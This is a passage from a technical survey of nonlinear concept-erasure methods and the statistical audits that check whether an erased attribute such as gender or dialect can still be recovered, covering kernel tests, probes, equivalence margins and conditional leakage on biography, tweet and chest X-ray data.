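Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with two earlier nonlinear erasers that use the coding rate instead of minimising a two-sample statistic. The coding rate is roughly the number of bits needed to describe a set of vectors to a fixed precision, and it grows as the vectors spread out. FaRM, from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), trains a neural network to spread out the representations within each concept class until the classes no longer form separate groups. The paper acknowledges that it has no principled way to choose the network. Four layers were enough for word vectors and biographies, but tweets needed seven.

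KRaM, from *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023), weights pairs of examples by how similar their concept labels are, which lets it handle continuous concepts too. Its objective penalises changes in the overall coding rate, because otherwise the network could expand the whole space without mixing the classes.

In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments on the biographies, FaRM and KRaM seemed to erase gender almost completely. Probe accuracy for gender was 58.8% after FaRM and 56.4% after KRaM, against 53.5% for guessing. But profession accuracy also fell sharply, from 80.0% to 55.6% after FaRM and 51.4% after KRaM.

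A second study, *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026), used stronger probes and found more leakage. It trained a neural network with two hidden layers three times and a support-vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel in seven settings, then reported the highest accuracy of the ten runs. On BERT's representations of biographies, the best of the earlier methods, which included FaRM and KRaM, still leaked 8 points. On two tweet datasets, the best leaked 9 and 12 points. Each of the two studies trained its own versions of the erasers, so the probes may not account for the whole difference.

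### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues also introduced Obliviator, which trains on HSIC. It repeats two steps:

1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, whose output has low HSIC with the concept label but high HSIC with the original representation and with the encoder's own input. If labels for a useful task are available, the loss also rewards high HSIC with those.
2. Among functions of the encoder's output that have zero covariance with the concept on the fitting data, find those most strongly related to the information worth keeping. These functions become the input to the next encoder.

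The second step reduces to an eigenvalue problem, using random Fourier features in place of the full kernel. Akbari and colleagues repeat both steps until the strongest probe performs close to chance. Obliviator reached this level on all three of their main datasets.

Erasing a concept lowers task accuracy more when the concept is closely related to the task. One experiment varied the share of each dialect among happy and sad tweets. When both dialects were equally common in each group, reducing dialect accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy from 75.4% to 74.5%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, sentiment accuracy fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

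With a characteristic kernel, zero HSIC means that the representation and the label are independent. But Obliviator's encoders are not guaranteed to reach zero, and Akbari and colleagues state that a theoretical guarantee for this kind of nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

One of their checks shows that relying on a single type of probe can be misleading. They trained a larger encoder on the HSIC objective without the second step, which reduces the output's dimension. Neural-network probes of the output performed at chance, but an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel reached about 80% accuracy. When they applied the second step, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM. Since a fixed map cannot add information about the label, the neural networks must have failed at first because the information was hard for them to learn, not because the encoder had removed it.

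### An autoencoder trained with HSIC

The third method separates erasing the concept from preserving everything else. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder whose encoder turns a representation X into a code Z with 512 numbers. The decoder then reconstructs X from Z and the concept label C. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. The loss is

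reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z, C).

After training, Z is the erased representation. Changing the label given to the decoder also converts a representation from one concept value to another.

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then no other code computed from X alone and independent of C keeps more information about X. The argument starts from an identity that holds whenever Z is a function of X and independent of C:

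I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The left side is the information the code keeps. On the right, H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X once the label is known, and the encoder cannot change it. H(X | Z, C) is the uncertainty that remains once the code is also known. Perfect reconstruction makes this last term zero, so the code keeps as much information as possible.

The theorem assumes independence, so it cannot show that a trained encoder has achieved it. In practice, the theorem guarantees what the method preserves, and an audit is still needed to check whether the concept has been removed. Simai and colleagues also assume that X combines the concept with other content that is statistically independent of it, but gender and profession are not independent. In a simulation where they made the concept and the other content increasingly dependent, prediction of the concept stayed close to chance,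 but the method gradually lost the content that overlapped with the concept.

They tested the method on the same three datasets that Akbari and colleagues used. The table shows results for the biographies, where always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time.

| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy | Profession accuracy with Obliviator at similar gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
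| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The higher figures for Obliviator generally come from the version trained with profession labels, which the autoencoder doesn't need. Before erasure, profession accuracy was about 81% for BERT, 85% for DeepSeek and 83% for Llama. Llama's small drop in profession accuracy partly reflects incomplete erasure, since the probe still beat guessing by 9 points. Simai and colleagues trained five versions of each method and reported the one with the best trade-off between the two accuracies, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

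### Auditing the autoencoder with other probes

The main results come from a neural network with five hidden layers, the strongest probe that Simai and colleagues found in their search. They also tried three other probes on the codes for BERT: a smaller multilayer perceptron (MLP), an SVM with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier.

| Dataset and concept | Majority baseline | MLP | SVM | Nearest neighbours |
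|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets labelled for mentions, dialect | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment, dialect | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

Most results were within about 3 points of the baseline, but no probe found the most leakage in every case. On the mention dataset, where the task is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, the nearest-neighbour classifier found 7.2 points of leakage and the MLP found 2.8. An audit that used only the MLP would have reported less than half of that leakage.

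### Auditing it with the training statistic

Simai and colleagues also tested the two tweet datasets with HSIC itself, using held-out examples. They computed the Gaussian kernel exactly for this test, whereas in training they had approximated it with random Fourier features. They ran a permutation test at the 5% level on 20 separate subsamples of each size. The table gives the number of subsamples in which the test rejected independence between code and dialect.

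| Examples per subsample | Mention dataset | Sentiment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With 1,000 examples, the erasure looks complete. With 5,000, about half or more of the tests reject independence between the code and dialect, whereas only one in 20 would do so by chance if the two were independent. For BERT's unedited representations, every test rejected independence with 1,000 examples. Erasure reduced HSIC on the mention dataset by a factor of at least 84, but the nearest-neighbour probe still reached 57.3%.

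The training statistic was therefore still useful on a large set of new examples. A rejection on fresh data is sound evidence that the concept remains, whatever the training objective was. Failing to reject means less, because training has specifically reduced the kind of difference that HSIC with this kernel detects most easily.

The results on the sentiment dataset are a reason to keep the training statistic alongside other methods. All three extra probes were within 1 point of the majority baseline, but half of the HSIC tests with 5,000 examples found a dependence. Because 63% of the tweets are in one dialect, weak evidence may change the probability of each dialect without changing which is more likely, and the probes' accuracy would then stay the same.

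### Using a different split, kernel and statistic

These results support auditing an eraser with data, a kernel and a statistic that it was not fitted to, though there is more evidence for some of these three requirements than for others.

The case for fresh data is the strongest because it follows from how the estimates work. At rank 125 on GloVe, LEOPARD fits 37,500 parameters to 10,777 examples, so it can cancel chance differences between the classes as well as real ones, and can push the unbiased estimate of MMD² below zero. As with LEACE, the eraser could then pass a permutation test on the examples used to fit it, even if new inputs still revealed the concept.

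Examples used to choose an eraser's settings aren't fresh test data either. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest choosing the highest rank at which a probe's validation accuracy stays below a threshold, but testing the chosen eraser on the same validation examples overstates how well it erases the concept.

For the kernel, the most direct evidence comes from an older type of method. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) removes a concept from the feature space of one kernel so that a linear classifier in that space can no longer find it. This worked reasonably well against classifiers with the same kernel, but neural networks and classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender. Akbari and colleagues point out that even when such a method succeeds completely in its own feature space, a classifier that is nonlinear in those features may still recover the concept.

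MMD and HSIC with a characteristic kernel are stricter, because a true value of zero would protect against every classifier. But training stops short of zero, so an audit with a different kernel can still reveal a difference between the classes. For example, an eraser trained at bandwidth 10 could leave one class with the three-valued distribution from earlier and the other with a normal distribution. The measured difference would be very small at bandwidth 10 but much larger at bandwidth 1.

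Experiments with trained erasers are consistent with this. On biographies at rank 150, the probe scored 61.8% after cascaded LEOPARD was trained with one bandwidth and 55.9% after it was trained with five. Akbari and colleagues' narrow-kernel SVM also detected information that their neural networks had missed. But neither experiment compared a test that used the training kernel with a test that used a different kernel.

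The purpose of changing the statistic is to check for differences that the training loss weights lightly. For an eraser trained on MMD, a sensible first check is the distance between the class means on fresh data, which takes little computation and targets the signal that LEOPARD appears to leave behind. Li and Chen's covariance test is a sensible second check, because a Gaussian kernel is weak at detecting covariance gaps in high dimensions. Several types of probe can then test for differences that neither check covers.

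No experiment in these papers tests the whole rule. A full test would mean auditing one trained eraser with the training kernel and with other kernels, on the fitting data and on fresh data, to see how much each change reveals. The HSIC test by Simai and colleagues comes closest, but it changed the data and kept essentially the same statistic. It covered one language model, one concept and 512-dimensional codes, so it is unclear how many examples the same test would need for an eraser whose output still has thousands of dimensions.

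## What do a test and a probe each say about whether the concept can be recovered?

A kernel test shows whether the two classes' representations differ, while a probe's accuracy shows how well one classifier can tell them apart. A large MMD guarantees that an accurate classifier exists, but a small MMD does not rule one out.

### The accuracy that an MMD guarantees

Let p and q be the densities of the two classes. Their total variation distance, TV, is half the integral of |p − q|. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the classes are equally common, the best classifier picks the class with the higher density at each point, and its accuracy is 1/2 + TV/2. For any kernel that is never negative and has k(x, x) = 1, such as the Gaussian,

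TV ≥ MMD / √2, so the best accuracy is at least 1/2 + MMD / (2√2).

To prove this, split p − q into its positive and negative parts. Each part has total mass TV, so dividing by TV turns them into two probability distributions, A and B, with p − q = TV · (A − B). MMD depends on the classes only through p − q, so

MMD² = TV² [ E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b) ],

where a and a′ are independent draws from A, and b and b′ from B. Because k(x, x) = 1, the kernel never exceeds 1, so the first two terms add up to at most 2. The last term only lowers the total, because the kernel is never negative. The bracket is therefore at most 2, which gives the bound.

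In the example of N(0,1) and N(0,4), MMD² is 0.094 at bandwidth 1. This guarantees that some classifier can reach an accuracy of at least about 61%, and the best classifier reaches 66%. At bandwidth 10, the guaranteed accuracy falls to 50.9%, although the two distributions have not changed.

The witness function f provides an actual classifier, with a slightly weaker guarantee. Scaled to norm 1, f takes values between −1 and 1, and its averages over the two classes differ by exactly the MMD. Predicting class 1 with probability (1 + f(x))/2 is therefore correct with probability 1/2 + MMD/4. Some fixed threshold on f does at least as well, so its accuracy here is at least 57.7%.

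Both guarantees refer to the true MMD. An auditor who has only an estimate should use a lower confidence limit instead.

### Why a small MMD sets no upper limit

A kernel averages over nearby points, so it can miss differences that alternate over short distances. Suppose the two classes have densities φ(x)(1 + cos ωx) and φ(x)(1 − cos ωx), where φ is the standard normal density. The more likely class then alternates between stripes of width π/ω. A classifier that predicts the more likely class in each stripe is right 82% of the time, however narrow the stripes are. But with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, MMD² falls from 0.0056 at ω = 4 to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ at ω = 10.

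The same mismatch also occurs in high dimensions, even without a fine pattern. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, every coordinate is ±1 in one class and normally distributed in the other. With the median bandwidth, MMD² is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which guarantees an accuracy of only 50.0004%, but the length of each representation separates the classes perfectly.

### Using a classifier as the test

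Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn an ordinary classifier into a test of whether two distributions are equal:

1. Label each example with the sample it came from.
2. Shuffle the examples and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Reject equality if the accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

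For two equally common classes with the same distribution, the accuracy is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/(2√n), where n is the number of test examples. With 2,400 test examples, the test rejects at the 5% level when accuracy exceeds 51.7%. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(1/4 − ε²) ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A probe with a true accuracy of 52.5% therefore gives a power of about 79%. The formula also shows the cost of splitting the data, since more training examples raise ε but leave fewer for testing.

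If one class is more common, a probe can exceed 50% accuracy by always guessing that class. *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by averaging the accuracies of the two classes, which makes chance 50% whatever their sizes. But a probe that always predicts the majority class still scores exactly 50%, even if its estimated probabilities contain information about the concept. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses those probabilities instead of the predicted classes. The predicted odds, multiplied by a known constant, estimate the ratio of the two class densities, so the test approximates a likelihood-ratio test. This could help with tweets like those in the study by Simai and colleagues, where 63% were in one dialect and HSIC detected a dependence that barely showed in the probes' accuracy.

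### Power and training

Neither classifier tests nor kernel tests are always more powerful. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared a small neural network with kernel tests at the 1% level. The network had a power of 100% in distinguishing conference papers on deep learning from papers on learning theory, and the full MMD test had 88%. On photographs of facial expressions, the full MMD test had a power of 100% and the network 99.7%. But in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Biggs and colleagues, MMD-FUSE was far more powerful than either classifier test.

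Kim and colleagues prove that the test's power approaches 100% as the sample grows, for any classifier whose true accuracy stays a fixed amount above chance. They also compare a test based on a linear classifier's accuracy with the best test, for two equally common classes whose normal distributions differ only in their means. The classifier-based test has a relative efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.56, so it needs about 1.8 times as many examples to match the best test's power.

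Formulas from Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, the first version of that paper, show how far detecting a difference can run ahead of exploiting it. Suppose that the representations have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, and that the class means are a distance of 1 apart. The best classifier is right 69% of the time. With 500 examples per class:

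- A direct test of the means has a power of about 85%.
- A linear classifier trained on half the examples and tested on the rest has a power of about 46%.
- A linear classifier trained on all the examples is right only about 55% of the time on new inputs.

The direct test only has to establish that the means differ, while the probe has to estimate the direction of the difference in 4,096 dimensions. The test can therefore be significant while the probe stays near chance, which may mean that the probe needs more examples.

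Kim and colleagues recommend a tailored statistic when data are scarce and the auditor can specify the likely difference, and a flexible classifier when data are plentiful and the difference is hard to specify. A covariance gap after LEACE is a difference the auditor can specify in advance, which favours Li and Chen's test. A neural network is more useful for detecting differences beyond the covariance.

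A kernel test with a fixed kernel has no training stage that can fail, whereas a probe's result depends on its architecture, learning rate and number of training steps. If training stalls, the classifier test loses power, but its false-positive rate doesn't rise.

Ramdas and colleagues describe two ways to calibrate a classifier test by shuffling labels. The auditor can shuffle only the test labels and score the same probe again, which checks whether that probe beats chance. Or the auditor can shuffle all the labels and retrain the probe each time, which checks whether the training procedure can produce a probe that beats chance. Ramdas and colleagues prefer retraining but expect only minor differences. Retraining with 999 shuffles requires training 1,000 probes, so shuffling only the test labels is more practical for large networks.

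### Interpreting the result

Accuracy is easier to interpret than an MMD because it is the share of people whose concept label someone could guess correctly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also use the predicted probabilities to find the examples where the distributions differ most, and the classifier's weights to find the features responsible. A kernel test's witness function serves the same purpose, but it is hard to inspect in thousands of dimensions.

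However, high accuracy alone doesn't show what kind of difference a classifier has found. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained classifiers to tell real photographs from images made by generative networks. The classifiers that worked from pixels were almost perfect whether the images looked good or bad, because all the generated images contained faint checkerboard patterns. A probe can likewise succeed by detecting traces added by a label-dependent eraser such as QLEACE.

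### When a test finds nothing

A test may fail to reject equality because there is no difference or because the sample was too small to detect one, and the p-value cannot distinguish these cases. Planting a known difference shows how large a difference the audit would probably have detected, and a confidence limit gives similar information from the audit's own result.

Suppose a probe scores exactly 50% on 300 test examples from two equally common classes. The one-sided 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is 54.7%. In an equivalence test, the auditor chooses a margin in advance, such as 2 percentage points above chance, and the null hypothesis is that the probe's true accuracy is at or above that margin. The auditor can claim that leakage to the probe is below the margin only if the upper limit is also below it. A small sample makes this claim harder to support, whereas in an ordinary test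 it makes a pass more likely.

The required samples are larger than many published test sets. If the probe is truly at chance, an 80% probability of passing at the 5% level takes the following numbers of test examples:

| Margin above chance | Test examples |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 620 |
| 2 points | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 15,500 |

The limit applies only to the probe the auditor trained. Someone with a better architecture or more training data might train a more accurate probe, and no number of test examples can rule that out.

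An upper confidence limit on MMD simultaneously bounds the difference between the class averages of every function whose norm under the kernel is at most 1. The NAMMD test applies the same idea to a rescaled MMD. But a classifier can still be perfectly accurate when this limit is small, as the example with ±1 coordinates shows. An equivalence test on MMD therefore supports a claim about smooth functions of the representation, but not about other classifiers.

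He and colleagues used a fixed margin to compare two erasers on chest X-rays. They shuffled the concept labels in the probes' training data, keeping each label within its diagnosis, and measured how well probes performed by chance. They set the margin at the 97.5th percentile of these results, which was 7.85 points of AUC. Changing the eraser made a difference of −0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 1.4, which lies within the margin. He and colleagues describe the margin as a detection limit, not an acceptable amount of extra leakage. A margin derived from noise gets wider as the experiment gets noisier, so an auditor who wants to claim that leakage is harmless should base the margin on the harm that leakage could cause.

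### When a test finds too much

With enough data, a test will reject equality even when the difference is too small to matter. With a million test examples, the classifier test rejects when accuracy exceeds 50.08%. A probe with a true accuracy of 50.1% would be significant in about two-thirds of audits, though it classifies only one more person per thousand correctly than guessing does.

The auditor should therefore report the size of the difference along with the p-value. For a probe, this is its accuracy with a confidence interval. For a kernel test, the MMD bound is useful only when it is well above 50%. A tiny but statistically significant MMD may reflect a negligible difference, or one that the kernel detects only weakly but another classifier could fully exploit. The practical way to investigate further is to train several probes.

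Whether a probe's accuracy is too low to matter also depends on how many inputs a recipient can combine. Suppose a probe identifies a writer's dialect from a single tweet with 55% accuracy. If its errors on different tweets are independent, a majority vote over 100 tweets by the same person is right about 84% of the time.

### Information that the task itself reveals

So far, the tests and probes have compared whole concept classes. This can mislead when the concept is correlated with a task that the representation must still support. In the hospital example, patients with a collapsed lung have chest tubes more often, so someone can guess whether a patient has a tube from the diagnosis alone. He and colleagues call this *imputation*. *Conditional leakage* is the information about the tube that the representation contains beyond what the diagnosis provides.

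Suppose an eraser has removed all conditional leakage. Representations with the same diagnosis then have the same distribution whether or not the patient has a tube. Let F₁ be that distribution for collapsed lungs and F₀ for the others. The tube and no-tube classes are mixtures of F₁ and F₀ in different proportions, and the difference between them is

(π₁ − π₀)(F₁ − F₀),

where π₁ and π₀ are again the shares of collapsed lungs among patients with and without a tube. Both TV and MMD between the tube classes therefore equal |π₁ − π₀| times the same distance between the diagnoses. Unless this is zero, a test with a characteristic kernel will reject equality once it has enough data. A concept correlated with the task must fail the overall test if the representation keeps information about the task, even when there is nothing further to erase.

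In the hospital's data, π₁ is 0.88 and π₀ is 0.11. If the representation revealed the diagnosis perfectly and nothing else, the best classifier for the tube would still average 88.6% accuracy over the two classes.

A representation that passes the overall test can still reveal the concept once the task label is known. He et al. prove that this conditional leakage is unavoidable if the representation is independent of a concept correlated with the task and keeps any information about the task. This extends the conflict between overall and within-task linear guardedness to all classifiers.

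Conditional leakage can also occur without any correlation. Let the task label W and the concept Z be independent fair coin flips, and let the representation be a single bit that is 1 when W and Z differ and 0 when they match. The bit is independent of Z, so the representation passes every overall test. But anyone who knows both W and the bit can work out Z exactly.

### The chest X-ray experiment

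He and colleagues tested these ideas on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. They computed representations with RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and used different patients to fit the eraser, train the probes and test the probes. They compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which equalises the tube and no-tube means within each diagnosis instead of overall. TC-LEACE applies the same map to every input, so it does not need a patient's diagnosis to edit their representation.

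The within-diagnosis AUC compares only pairs of patients with the same diagnosis, so knowing the diagnosis cannot raise it above 50%. The rows for the chest tube use the better of a logistic regression and a neural network.

| AUC | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, overall | 93.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Chest tube, within diagnosis | 87.0% | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 90.7% | 73.1% | 86.5% |

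After LEACE, the representation still adds information about tubes beyond the diagnosis, as the within-diagnosis AUC of 77.1% shows. An auditor could miss this by looking only at the overall AUC of 80.4%, which is below the 88.6% that someone could reach from the diagnosis alone. LEACE lowered the overall AUC by making the diagnosis harder to read from the representation. TC-LEACE erases about as well as LEACE within diagnoses and preserves far more of the linear signal for collapsed lungs, though its overall AUC makes it look like the weaker eraser.

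Only 170 patients in the data have images that show a tube without a collapsed lung, about 34 in each test fold, so the results for that group are less certain. Conditional audits generally have this problem, because splitting by task leaves fewer examples in each comparison.

A third method, which regresses the representations on the tube label and subtracts the fitted component, made conditional leakage worse than no erasure. It raised a neural network's within-diagnosis AUC by 6.6 to 14.2 points across three image networks. The subtracted component includes the part of the tube difference that comes from the diagnosis. Patients with the same diagnosis don't differ in that part, so subtracting it pushes those with and without tubes apart.

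The distinction between overall and within-task AUC mattered much less on photographs of celebrities. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes, most of them weakly correlated, with four networks. After LEACE, the two AUCs differed by only about 0.3 points on average. The choice of probe mattered far more, since overall AUCs were 54% to 55% for linear probes and 86% to 90% for neural networks.

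To run a kernel test for conditional leakage, the auditor can compute the statistic within each task class, add the results, and shuffle concept labels only among examples with the same task label. A continuous task variable, such as a patient's age, has no classes to split by, so *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) reweights one sample to give the variable the same distribution in both samples. If the weights are correct and the conditional distributions are equal, any classifier's weighted accuracy is exactly 1/2. The auditor has to estimate the weights, and the method uses extra data for this because the test depends on their precision.

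### Conditional and nonlinear leakage after eight erasers

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* reports both kinds of leakage for a range of erasers, including a new one. It scores leakage as twice the average accuracy over the two concept classes, minus 1, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect prediction. To measure conditional leakage, the study trains a separate linear probe within each task class and uses the true task label to choose between them. To measure nonlinear leakage, it trains a neural network with up to three hidden layers on all the data.

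The table covers a dataset of biographies of surgeons and nurses, with gender as the concept, and a dataset of tweets, with dialect as the concept. Every edited representation had overall linear leakage below 10%.

| Eraser | Gender, conditional | Gender, nonlinear | Dialect, conditional | Dialect, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 98.9% | 61.8% | 56.0% |
| LEACE | 95.1% | 98.1% | 38.1% | 55.1% |
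| LEOPARD | 95.0% | 98.0% | 35.8% | 53.5% |
| Obliviator | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.8% | 50.0% |
| KRaM | 58.7% | 76.6% | 23.6% | 36.4% |

A linear probe that knew each person's profession predicted gender almost as well as a neural network that did not. Much of the surviving information is therefore linear within each profession, but a linear probe misses it when the professions are pooled. Erasing gender overall conflicts strongly with erasing it within each profession in this dataset, because profession and gender agree for 88% of people, counting female nurses and male surgeons as agreement.

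The figures for LEOPARD and Obliviator understate what these methods can do. The study chose each method's settings to preserve task accuracy, subject only to the 10% limit on overall linear leakage, whereas Akbari and colleagues ran Obliviator until their strongest nonlinear probe was close to chance. Choosing settings by a linear measure can leave a nonlinear eraser barely stronger than a linear one.

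Conditional and nonlinear leakage can also move in opposite directions. The study tested a step that tries to separate the concept from the task before erasure. In one dataset of online comments, the concept was whether a comment mentions gender or sexual orientation. Adding the step before LEACE cut conditional leakage from 33.4% to 10.2%, but nonlinear leakage rose from 36.0% to 37.8%.

### Leakage through predicted classes

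A recipient who sees only a linear classifier's predictions, and not the representations, can sometimes recover a concept that the representations linearly guard. Ravfogel and colleagues show that this can happen when the classifier has more than two output classes.

In an example based on theirs, the representations form four equally common tight clusters. Class 1 of the concept occupies the clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 0 those at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both class means are zero, so the representation linearly guards the concept. Now take a linear classifier with four outputs whose scores are

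x₁ + x₂, −x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

The highest score identifies the quadrant, and the quadrant determines the concept. Each score has the same average in both concept classes, as linear guardedness requires, but the classifier recovers the concept by picking the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. A language model takes a similar step when it picks its next word from a linear layer's scores, so its choice of words can still depend on a concept erased just before that layer.

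Ravfogel and colleagues show that the leakage is limited when there are only two output classes, but their result needs a stronger condition than equal means. Suppose the concept classes are equally common and no linear threshold predicts the concept with accuracy above 1/2 + ε. Then the share of people who receive a positive prediction differs by at most 2ε between the concept classes, because a larger difference would let the classifier's predictions identify the concept more accurately than the condition allows. The four clusters don't meet this condition for small ε, because predicting class 1 only when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1 is right 75% of the time.

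Ravfogel and colleagues also tested BERT's representations of biographies after training a projection to remove gender from them. When they trained a classifier to choose labels that would reveal gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover almost all of the gender information. With two professions, ordinary profession classifiers revealed much less than classifiers trained to expose gender. The result for four to eight labels is therefore a worst case, and a typical classifier with many professions may reveal less.

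A test of the full distributions would detect the difference in the example with four clusters, since the covariance between the two coordinates is +1 in one concept class and −1 in the other. When a recipient will see only the predictions of one known classifier, the auditor can instead compare how often each predicted label occurs in the two concept classes. With 28 professions, this test compares 28 frequencies instead of thousands of coordinates, so a few thousand examples can give good power. The auditor should also compare men and women who have the same actual profession, because an accurate classifier's predictions will otherwise reflect the different shares of men and women in each profession.
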